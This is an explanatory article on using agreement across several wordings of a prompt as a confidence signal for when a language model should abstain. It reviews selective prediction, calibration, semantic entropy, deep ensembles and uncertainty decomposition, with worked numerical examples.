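# Agreement across prompts as a signal for when a language model should abstain

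## What do selective prediction, ensembles and prompt agreement mean?

Selective prediction means letting a model answer some questions and decline the rest, so that the answers it gives are more reliable. To choose which questions to decline, the system needs a measure of confidence. One candidate for language models is prompt agreement, which is how far a model's answers match when it is asked the same question in several wordings. The system answers if they match and abstains if they differ widely, either declining the question or passing it to a person or another system. The idea borrows from ensembles, which are sets of separately trained models whose outputs a system combines or compares. Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a familiar warning of error.

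### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user normally sees only one answer drawn from it.

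Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores. Suppose three one-token answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.1, the first answer has a probability of more than 99.99%, and the second turns up about once in 22,000 draws. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) used a temperature of 1.0 to get several varied answers to compare and 0.1 to get a nearly fixed one.

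The model's probabilities depend on the exact tokens of the prompt, so a paraphrase (a rewording meant to keep the question's meaning and its correct answer) has its own distribution. Training tends to make the distributions for two wordings similar, but doesn't guarantee that they match. Suppose one wording of a question about Australia's capital gives Canberra 55% and Sydney 45%, while another gives Canberra 48% and Sydney 52%. At a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the model would always answer "Canberra" to the first wording and "Sydney" to the second, so repeating either prompt would not reveal its uncertainty.

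The prompt template, meaning the instructions and layout around the question, can shift the answer in the same way. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) examined prompts that add a person's social background to tasks such as judging whether a text is toxic, and found that results varied widely depending on how the prompt was written. Newer models may vary less than the ones in that study, but they still compute a separate distribution for each string.

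### The option to decline

Machines that can reject an input instead of answering predate modern neural networks. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) described a system for reading characters corrupted by poor printing or electrical noise. It had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and used statistical decision theory to choose the channel with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered a second criterion, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

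This early work assumed that the designer fully knew the underlying probability distributions. The modern framing, which drops that assumption, dates to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They split the system into two functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to release the prediction, and they described the whole by two numbers:

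- Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the questions that it answers.

Neither selective risk nor coverage is very informative without the other, because a system that declines every question makes no errors but is useless. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also analysed a rule much like abstention by agreement. It considers every candidate classifier that labels the training data correctly, and rejects any new case on which these classifiers are not unanimous. In their setting the rule never errs, and no other error-free rule can answer more cases. It never errs because they assume that the labels are noise-free and that the true classifier is among the candidates, so a unanimous answer must be correct. Agreement across prompts carries no such guarantee, because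 a model that has learned something false may give the same false answer to every wording.

Low confidence is only one reason to abstain. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists three: the question is unanswerable or ambiguous, the model is likely to get it wrong, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Prompt agreement is meant to detect the second. Agreement can also be low in the first case, since a model that knows all the relevant facts may still give different answers to an ambiguous question.

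### Ten questions, ranked

The deciding function usually gives each answer a confidence score and releases the answers that score at or above a threshold. Here are ten invented questions, ordered by score.

| Rank | Confidence score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | right |
| 3 | 0.95 | right |
| 4 | 0.93 | right |
| 5 | 0.91 | right |
| 6 | 0.89 | wrong |
| 7 | 0.86 | right |
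| 8 | 0.75 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.65 | wrong |

At 100% coverage, the system answers all ten questions and gets four wrong, a selective risk of 40%. With a threshold of 0.80, it declines the last three questions, which lowers coverage to 70%. One of the seven remaining answers is wrong, so the risk is 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.92 leaves only the top four questions, all answered correctly, so coverage is 40% and the risk is zero. The higher threshold also withholds two correct answers, at ranks 5 and 7.

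Risk can rise as coverage shrinks. If the wrong answer at rank 6 were at rank 2 instead, risk would still be 14% at 70% coverage, but it would be 25% (one in four) at 40% coverage. The stricter threshold would make the system less reliable because it would keep the error and drop three right answers.

Selective prediction can greatly reduce errors when the confidence score is good. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes. When it answered only the 79% of test pictures on which it was most confident, its error rate on those pictures was 0.9%.

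### Ranking and calibration

Researchers often compare confidence scores using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require picking a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in all but one pair (ranks 6 and 7), so the AUROC is 23/24, or 96%. If the wrong answer at rank 6 moved up to rank 2, the right answer would have the higher score in only 19 pairs, and the AUROC would drop to 79%.

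Calibration is a different property: how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They measure how far a model departs from this with the expected calibration error. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers.

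The ten questions do badly on this measure. Using five equal bins between 0 and 1, only the top two contain anything.

- The bin above 0.8 holds seven answers with an average confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.86, a gap of about 0.07.
- The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds three answers with an average confidence of 0.70, and all three are wrong, a gap of 0.70.

The average of the gaps, weighted by seven tenths and three tenths, gives an expected calibration error of 0.26. This score ranks answers almost perfectly but overstates the chance of being right by 26 percentage points on average. Conversely, a score of 0.6 for every question would be perfectly calibrated here, because six of the ten answers are right, but it would not help in choosing which to decline.

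A threshold uses only the order of the scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the ideal score for selective prediction has to rank answers coherently, but its absolute values do not matter. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for example by setting the threshold at 0.9 and expecting nine in ten of the borderline answers to be right. A developer can often repair poor calibration afterwards by fitting a correction on questions with known answers. If the correction only stretches or squeezes the scale, it does not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

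### Where confidence scores come from

The most direct source of a confidence score is token probability, the probability the model gave to its answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out its main weakness for free text. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", and so look unsure of the answer when only the wording is uncertain.

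A second source is the model's own stated confidence, which the user can request as a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" along with the answer. This is easy to obtain but imprecise. Across 10 tasks and 30 models, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only weak answer-by-answer alignment between models' stated confidence and their internal signals. Models tuned to follow instructions often remained overconfident.

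Resampling means drawing several random answers from the model to one unchanged prompt and looking at how much they vary. The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced to deal with the phrasing problem. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a number of answers to the question.
2. Group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if, read in the context of the question, each implies the other.
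3. Add up the probability p of each group and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p. It is zero when all the answers share one meaning and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

Their example is a question about the capital of France. If the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the ordinary and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two answers merge into one group with a probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33.

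*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) tested the score on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 79%, against 69% for ordinary entropy. The models were open ones such as LLaMA 2, now well behind the frontier, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the AUROC values themselves. A version that counts the answers in each group instead of using their probabilities did about as well. Neither version can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

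The last of the usual sources is an ensemble, in which several separately trained models answer the same question and the spread of their answers serves as the score. Kuhn and colleagues expected that an ensemble would probably improve their results, but they did not build one because training several large models independently is often too expensive.

Researchers have looked before for substitutes for ensembles that need less computation. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times with random parts switched off and treats the variation as if it came from an ensemble. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it did about as well as the network's ordinary top softmax probability. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it did clearly worse: at 60% coverage its error rate was above 20%, against 10% for the ordinary probability. Variation within one model is therefore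 not always as good a signal as disagreement among several, and it can be worse than the model's ordinary probability.

### Prompts in place of models

Prompt agreement is another such substitute. It treats different prompts to one model as members of an ensemble, and the system abstains when their answers disagree. Suppose a system asks for Australia's capital in five wordings and gets "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once. The simplest score is the share of answers that match the most common one, here 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7 the system answers "Canberra", and with a threshold of 0.9 it abstains.

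Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) proposed using prompt agreement to estimate a language model's confidence in *Strength in Numbers*. They report that these estimates are better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. That is encouraging, but it concerns calibration, while a system that abstains below a threshold depends on how well the estimates rank correct answers above wrong ones. The ten questions above show how much calibration and ranking can differ.

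Prompt agreement is appealing largely because it needs only the text a model returns and works on any model without further training. Many commercial models are available only through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a program sends a prompt and receives text. Wang and Zhang note that these interfaces often withhold the token probabilities and the network's internal states. Without them, users can't use the first source of confidence above or any method that inspects the network. They also can't train separate copies of the same model for an ensemble, because they have no access to the weights or the training data.

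Checking agreement across prompts takes more calls to the model than asking once. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the methods that reword the prompt used the original question and four rewrites, so each question took five calls, plus the work of producing the rewrites. Resampling in the same tests also used five answers per question. Since the two approaches need a similar amount of computation, rewording is worth using only if it catches errors that resampling misses.

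## Why does agreement within an ensemble say anything about error?

Agreement among models is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the models would make different mistakes when wrong. If they all learned the same false rule, they will all give the same wrong answer, and querying more such models adds no evidence. The value of agreement therefore depends on what makes the members of an ensemble differ.

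### Training one network several times

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed what is now the usual kind of neural ensemble. A developer trains several copies of a network, five by default, each on the whole dataset but with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the copies' predicted probabilities.

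Older ensembles often trained each member on its own random sample of the training data, which is called bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from. Random starting weights and shuffled training data produced enough variation without it. They also cite the statistician Leo Breiman's result on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Breiman bounded a forest's error using the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. The bound is lower when the trees are individually accurate and err in different places.

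Copies trained on the same data can differ because the data do not determine every answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Suppose that in a set of training photos every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One copy might tell them apart mainly by shape and another mainly by background. Both would do equally well on more such photos, but they would disagree about a cow on a beach.

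Disagreement within an ensemble can expose gaps in the training data, but not errors that every member learns from that data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did predict the label in the training data, so any copy of the classifier trained to do well on that data would learn to use it. The copies would then agree that a harmless lesion with ink around it was cancer.

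Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained from different random starts reached similar accuracy with almost unrelated weights, and that their predictions differed much more than those of snapshots from a single training run. The team also made variants of one trained network, for example by dropout, and their predictions stayed close to the original's. That may help explain why Monte Carlo dropout did poorly on ImageNet in Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests.

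Members that share weights can be even more alike. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined BatchEnsemble, a method that uses fewer computing resources because the members share most of their weights. Four members trained on handwritten digits almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, while separately trained copies disagreed substantially. Different prompts to one language model all use the same weights, which is a reason to doubt that the answers vary as those of separately trained copies do.

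### Five voters

Suppose five models answer a yes/no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 0.1681. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. They are therefore unanimous on about 17% of questions, and the chance that a unanimous answer is right is

0.1681 / (0.1681 + 0.0024) = 98.6%.

Now suppose that, with probability 0.5, all five give the same randomly drawn answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they answer independently, as before.

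- All five are right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1681 = 0.4340.
- All five are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0024 = 0.1512.

A unanimous answer is now right with probability 0.4340 / (0.4340 + 0.1512), or 74.2%. The voters are unanimous far more often than before, on 59% of questions, but their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one voter's answer. The table gives the same calculation for every possible split.

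| Split | Share of questions, independent | Majority right, independent | Share of questions, with copying | Majority right, with copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 59% | 74.2% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% | 19% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% | 22% | 70.0% |

When voters might be copying one another, a 4–1 split is better evidence that the majority answer is right than unanimity is, because a lone dissenter proves that the voters were not copying. A system that answered only when all five agreed would keep the less reliable answers and reject better ones.

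A simple formula expresses how much correlation costs. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the average has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rv to the sum. The number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance is

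n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of voters. In the copying example r is 0.5, so the five voters count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Ten would count as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 2, however many voters there are. If r were 0.1, five voters would count as about 3.6 and the limit would be 10. When errors are strongly correlated, finding voters who err differently helps much more than adding voters of the same kind.

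The formula gives the variance of an average, which does not by itself determine how reliable a unanimous answer is. Suppose the correlation arises because some questions are harder than others, instead of from copying. On each question, all five voters have the same chance of being right and vote independently given that chance. The chance varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With the same 70% average accuracy and the same correlation of 0.5, a unanimous answer is again more reliable than a 4–1 majority, and is right 81% of the time compared with 63%. To find out how reliable a given level of agreement is, a developer has to test it on questions with known answers.

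### Disagreement rates and error rates

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the rate at which two models disagree, which can be measured without known answers, can be used to estimate their error rate. They trained the same network twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and compared the two copies' predictions on new images. If each copy is wrong on a share ε of the images, the disagreement rate could range from zero, if they make identical errors, to 2ε, if their errors never overlap. In practice it was close to ε. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, copies with different random starts had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

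Jiang and colleagues call this match the generalization disagreement equality. They proved that it holds exactly, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is class-wise calibrated. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of copies that vote for it. Class-wise calibration means that, for every class and every value q, among the inputs where the ensemble's confidence in that class is q, a fraction q belong to it.

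The proof is short for yes/no questions. Take all the questions on which a share q of the copies answer "yes".

1. Two randomly chosen copies disagree if the first answers "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, "yes" is correct on a share q of these questions, and a random copy gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. On the other 1 − q of the questions, "no" is correct and a random copy is wrong with probability q. The error rate is again 2q(1 − q).
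3. The two rates match at every value of q, so they match over the whole dataset.

If the ensemble is calibrated, the true answers are distributed like one more copy's votes, so a copy is wrong as often as it disagrees with another copy. For example, on questions where 80% of the copies say "yes", both rates are 32%.

Even when the equality holds, two copies share many errors. Suppose each is wrong on 20 of 100 yes/no questions and they disagree on 20. Exactly one copy is wrong in each disagreement, so each copy makes ten of its errors there. Its other ten errors are on questions that both copies get wrong. A system that abstained whenever the two disagreed would answer 80 questions and get ten wrong. Its selective risk would fall from 20% to 12.5%, but half of each copy's errors would remain. The correlation between the copies' scores is 0.375 in this example. If every pair in a larger ensemble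 were like this one, the ensemble's effective number of voters could never exceed about 2.7.

The calibration condition is also demanding. At q = 1, it requires an answer to be right whenever every possible copy gives it. The theorem therefore assumes there are no unanimous errors, such as those the ink marks would cause, even though these are the most dangerous errors for an abstention rule.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the condition can fail where the result would be most useful. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes many of its images from ImageNet. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They also point out that checking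 calibration on a new dataset requires the correct labels, and someone who has those labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper.

The criticism applies more to the explanation than to the pattern. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off even as calibration got worse, so something other than calibration seems to keep them close. Jiang and colleagues also found that the two roughly matched in many, but not all, of their tests on pictures in a different style from the training images. When they started from networks already trained on ImageNet, the exceptions were the shifts from photos to cartoons, photos to sketches and sketches to photos. Without labels, a user can't be sure whether the match will hold on a new dataset.

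### Accuracy on a new dataset

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial check by comparing hundreds of networks on familiar data and on shifted data, such as the same kinds of pictures with fog added. For many shifts, plotting the networks' accuracy on the shifted data against their accuracy on the familiar data gives nearly a straight line, after both axes are transformed by the probit function Φ⁻¹ (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve). The team found that when this happens, agreement between pairs of networks also falls on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

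Finding the agreement line requires no labels for the shifted data. The simpler version of their method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the shifted data.
2. Fit a line to these pairs of numbers on the probit scale, to get a slope a and an intercept b.
3. Estimate a network's accuracy on the shifted data as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(its accuracy on familiar data) + b).

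For CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures, this line predicts 88.3% accuracy on foggy ones, compared with 87.4% from the line fitted to actual accuracies.

A refined version of the method was off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, and 1.3 points on a set of satellite images. It was off by about five points on images of cancer tissue and on wildlife camera photos. On those two datasets neither accuracy nor agreement fell close to a line, so a user could have seen from the agreement plot that the estimate was unreliable. The generalization disagreement equality has no such check. However, the estimate can be biased even when disagreement is linear. In the mathematical model studied in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line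 in High Dimensions* (2023), the lines for error and disagreement then have the same slope but can have different intercepts.

Language models add a difficulty because developers often make several versions by fine-tuning (briefly training further) one pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that if these versions differ only in the order or selection of the fine-tuning examples, they agree too much on shifted data, so the method tends to overestimate their accuracy. Starting each version with a different random final layer largely fixed this. On reading-comprehension questions about Reddit posts, the accuracy estimates had an average relative error of 3.5% with random final layers and 9.6% when only the order of the data changed. The models, which included GPT-2, were small by current standards, but the study shows that a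 shared starting point can make agreement an unreliable signal of accuracy.

Agreement-on-the-line estimates accuracy over a whole dataset. A correct estimate of 88% does not identify which 12% of answers are wrong. An abstention rule has to do that, so it needs wrong answers to have lower agreement than right ones. Agreement can estimate accuracy well even when it doesn't separate the two. Baek and colleagues got good accuracy estimates from snapshots of a single training run, the kind of closely related networks that Fort and colleagues found to make similar predictions. Such snapshots can estimate average accuracy well while sharing most of their individual errors.

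### One larger model instead

Running an ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much computation as running one of them. A developer could use that computation to run a single larger network instead. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that disagreement within the ensemble adds little that the larger network lacks.

They start by defining a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability it gives class i. The uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. Suppose two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with the rest going to "dog". Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction, 0.7 for "cat", has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference of 0.08 is the variance, which measures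 how much the networks disagree.

Many researchers had attributed the ensemble's greater uncertainty on unfamiliar images to this second part. Abe and colleagues tested this on 13 ensembles of image classifiers. Disagreement rose on shifted data, but it was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally unsure. Shifted images produced more disagreement because each network was less sure of them, which was already visible in its own probabilities.

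They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of similar overall performance, measuring how much each improved on a single small network for each image. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. They interpret this to mean that ensemble members disagree on the inputs where a larger model would do better. Ensembles also did not lose less accuracy on shifted data than single networks that were equally accurate on familiar data.

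Disagreement can still serve as a warning, because a small model often gets wrong the inputs on which a larger model would do better. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve on a given network, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They tested only image classifiers and caution that the results may not apply to other kinds of ensemble, such as random forests.

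Later work by some of the same researchers supports them. Abe and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that ensembles of large networks often performed worse when their members were forced to disagree more, while discouraging disagreement often did no harm. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, made the argument mathematically for simplified networks that compute a fixed set of random features and train only the final layer. If each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinite one's. This variance measures uncertainty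 in the usual statistical sense only under special assumptions.

Other results favour ensembles. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, joined the internal features of networks trained from different seeds. The combination did substantially better on several new tasks and datasets than a single network of the same total size, even though the separate networks had performed alike. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on a fixed 200 million tokens of text and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. They extrapolated that the loss would fall to 3.43 if a single model were made ever larger, and to 3.34 if ever more models of 300 million parameters were added to an ensemble. An ensemble of three such models already had a loss below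 3.43.

The theory and these experiments may both be right, since they cover different conditions. Dern and colleagues assume little or no regularization (a penalty on large weights), while Kim and colleagues needed about 30 times the usual amount to get the best results from their largest models. The theory also assumes the features are fixed in advance, so it leaves out one likely reason why ensembles help. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, argue that many images contain several features that would each identify them, such as a car's wheels and headlights, and that separately trained copies of a model learn different ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which discusses evidence from both sides, calls the problem of producing such variety on purpose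 "still quite open".

Work by Zhang and Bottou and by Kim and colleagues shows that ensembles can improve predictions, but it doesn't show that disagreement identifies individual wrong answers better than a larger model's probabilities would. When a provider withholds those probabilities, measuring disagreement can still be worthwhile, even if it would add nothing to them.

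## Do several prompts to one model behave like an ensemble?

A language model can be written as a function f(s, w) that takes the full text of the prompt, s, and the weights learned in training, w, and returns a probability distribution over answers. An ensemble of five runs the same prompt through five sets of weights, computing f(s, w₁) to f(s, w₅), while prompt agreement uses one set of weights and varies the prompt, computing f(s₁, w) to f(s₅, w). Both methods produce five distributions over the same answers, so the system can average them, count votes or measure their spread with the same formulas.

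Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, proposed using several prompts to one model as a practical alternative to training and running several language models, but the same formulas can measure different things in the two cases. Every possible prompt can be thought of as a point on a map, coloured by the model's most likely answer. Rewording a question moves the point a little, and the answer changes only if the point crosses a border. Training another copy of the model redraws the borders instead. If a question lies deep inside a region with the wrong colour, slightly rewording it won't expose the error, but another copy of the model may give a different answer.

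### Templates and paraphrases

A prompt can vary in the template or in the question itself. Let q be the question and t(q) the text that template t produces from it. Each template defines a function g(q) = f(t(q), w). For example, putting "Answer in one word" before the question gives one function, and putting "You are a geography teacher" before it gives another. These functions share all their weights, but each has its own accuracy over a set of questions, as the members of an ensemble do. A developer can measure that accuracy, then drop a bad template or count a good one's answers more heavily.

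Paraphrases keep the template fixed and replace the question q with q₁, q₂ and so on, so they test one function at several nearby inputs. The third paraphrase of a question about Australia has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of a question about chemistry, so a developer can't treat them as the same ensemble member and measure its accuracy. A fixed rewriting rule, such as putting every question in lower case, is an exception because it applies to all questions alike, as a template does.

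Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, tested rewording the instructions and rewording the question on 100 questions from QASPER, a dataset about research papers. They drew ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. They also asked questions without the text needed to answer them, to see whether confidence would drop. With reworded instructions, confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 76.6%. With reworded questions, the AUROC was 48.2%, about the same as guessing. When the model got an irrelevant text instead of none, the figures were 69.9% for reworded instructions and 62.1% for reworded questions.

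Rewording the question also reduced accuracy on QASPER to 43.7%, from 56.5% with one fixed prompt, so some of the rewordings may have damaged the question. On 30 competition mathematics problems the order was reversed, with accuracy of 12.6% for reworded questions and 7.2% for reworded instructions. The samples are small, but they suggest that results for templates may not apply to paraphrases.

### Splitting the uncertainty

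Researchers who study ensembles often split the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts, much as Abe and colleagues did with variance. The version with entropy carries over to prompts. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, write a single formula for both cases, in which the symbol θ stands for either a set of weights or a prompt. For a question q and an answer Y,

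H(Y | q) = average over θ of H(Y | q, θ) + I(Y; θ | q).

The left side is the entropy of the answer distribution averaged over all the prompts. The first term on the right is the average entropy within one prompt. The second is the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much knowing which prompt the system sent would help predict the answer. It is zero when every prompt gives the same distribution, and with n equally weighted prompts it can't exceed log₂ n bits.

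Here are three cases with two equally weighted prompts about Australia's capital. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra", and the entropies are in bits.

| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Total entropy | Average per prompt | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

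In the first row, the average distribution is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. The distribution for each prompt has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the prompts. Someone who saw the output for only one of these prompts would think the model was fairly sure.

The second row has the same total, but none of it comes from disagreement between the prompts. The model is evenly split between two answers under each prompt, and resampling either one would reveal that. In the third row, the model is almost certain of a wrong answer under both prompts. Both terms are close to zero, so neither rewording nor resampling gives the system a reason to abstain.

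Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measure a model's sensitivity to phrasing by dividing the second term by the total. The ratio is 0.53 in the first row and zero in the other two. It can't serve as a confidence score by itself, because it doesn't distinguish complete uncertainty from near certainty. Cox and colleagues compute it from variance instead of entropy, because entropy requires sorting answers into separate classes, which ignores partial similarities between them. They turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measure how far these lists spread. Variance splits into a part within wordings and a part between them, as entropy does.

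A count of matching answers doesn't measure the disagreement term directly. In the earlier example, one wording gives Canberra 55% and another gives it 48%, so the total entropy is almost 1 bit and the disagreement is only 0.004 bits. At a temperature of zero, however, the two wordings always yield different answers, so the disagreement becomes a full bit and the entropy within each prompt falls to zero. At a temperature of 1, if the system draws one answer per prompt, two prompts like those in the second row would give different answers half the time, even though their distributions are identical. To separate the two terms, a system needs either the answer probabilities or more than one answer to each prompt.

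### The dispute over "epistemic"

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the standard definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and in language it includes questions with several valid answers and ambiguous phrases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better training data can reduce it.

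In a Bayesian neural network, the mutual information term closely fits the second definition. The posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, describes how plausible each set of weights is given the training data. When there is little data, many sets of weights are plausible and their predictions may disagree. With more data, the posterior typically narrows and the disagreement shrinks.

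Researchers disagree on what to call the term when θ is a prompt. Cox and colleagues call it both epistemic uncertainty and "paraphrase uncertainty". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classes the uncertainty added by varying the prompt as aleatoric, and argues that methods that mix it with the model's epistemic uncertainty exaggerate the total. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues call variation across paraphrases "input ambiguity" and separate it from "knowledge gaps", which they measure by varying the weights. They cite Kirchhof and others, who argue that the classical definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended conversation.

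Cox and colleagues have a good argument that the uncertainty revealed by varying the prompt is epistemic. The right answer to a question depends on its meaning, not its wording. Training teaches a model to map sequences of tokens to answers, and a model that had learned the underlying rule would give the same distribution for every wording. If the distributions differ, the model has fitted to particular wordings, which Cox and colleagues treat as a kind of generalization error. Better training could remove that error, so it isn't noise in the world.

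Tonolini and colleagues published a method called Bayesian Prompt Ensembles in 2024. As Nemani and colleagues describe it, the method treats prompts with the same meaning as competing hypotheses, gives each a weight fitted on labelled examples, and interprets the variation across them as epistemic uncertainty. The prompts serve the same role as posterior samples in a Bayesian network.

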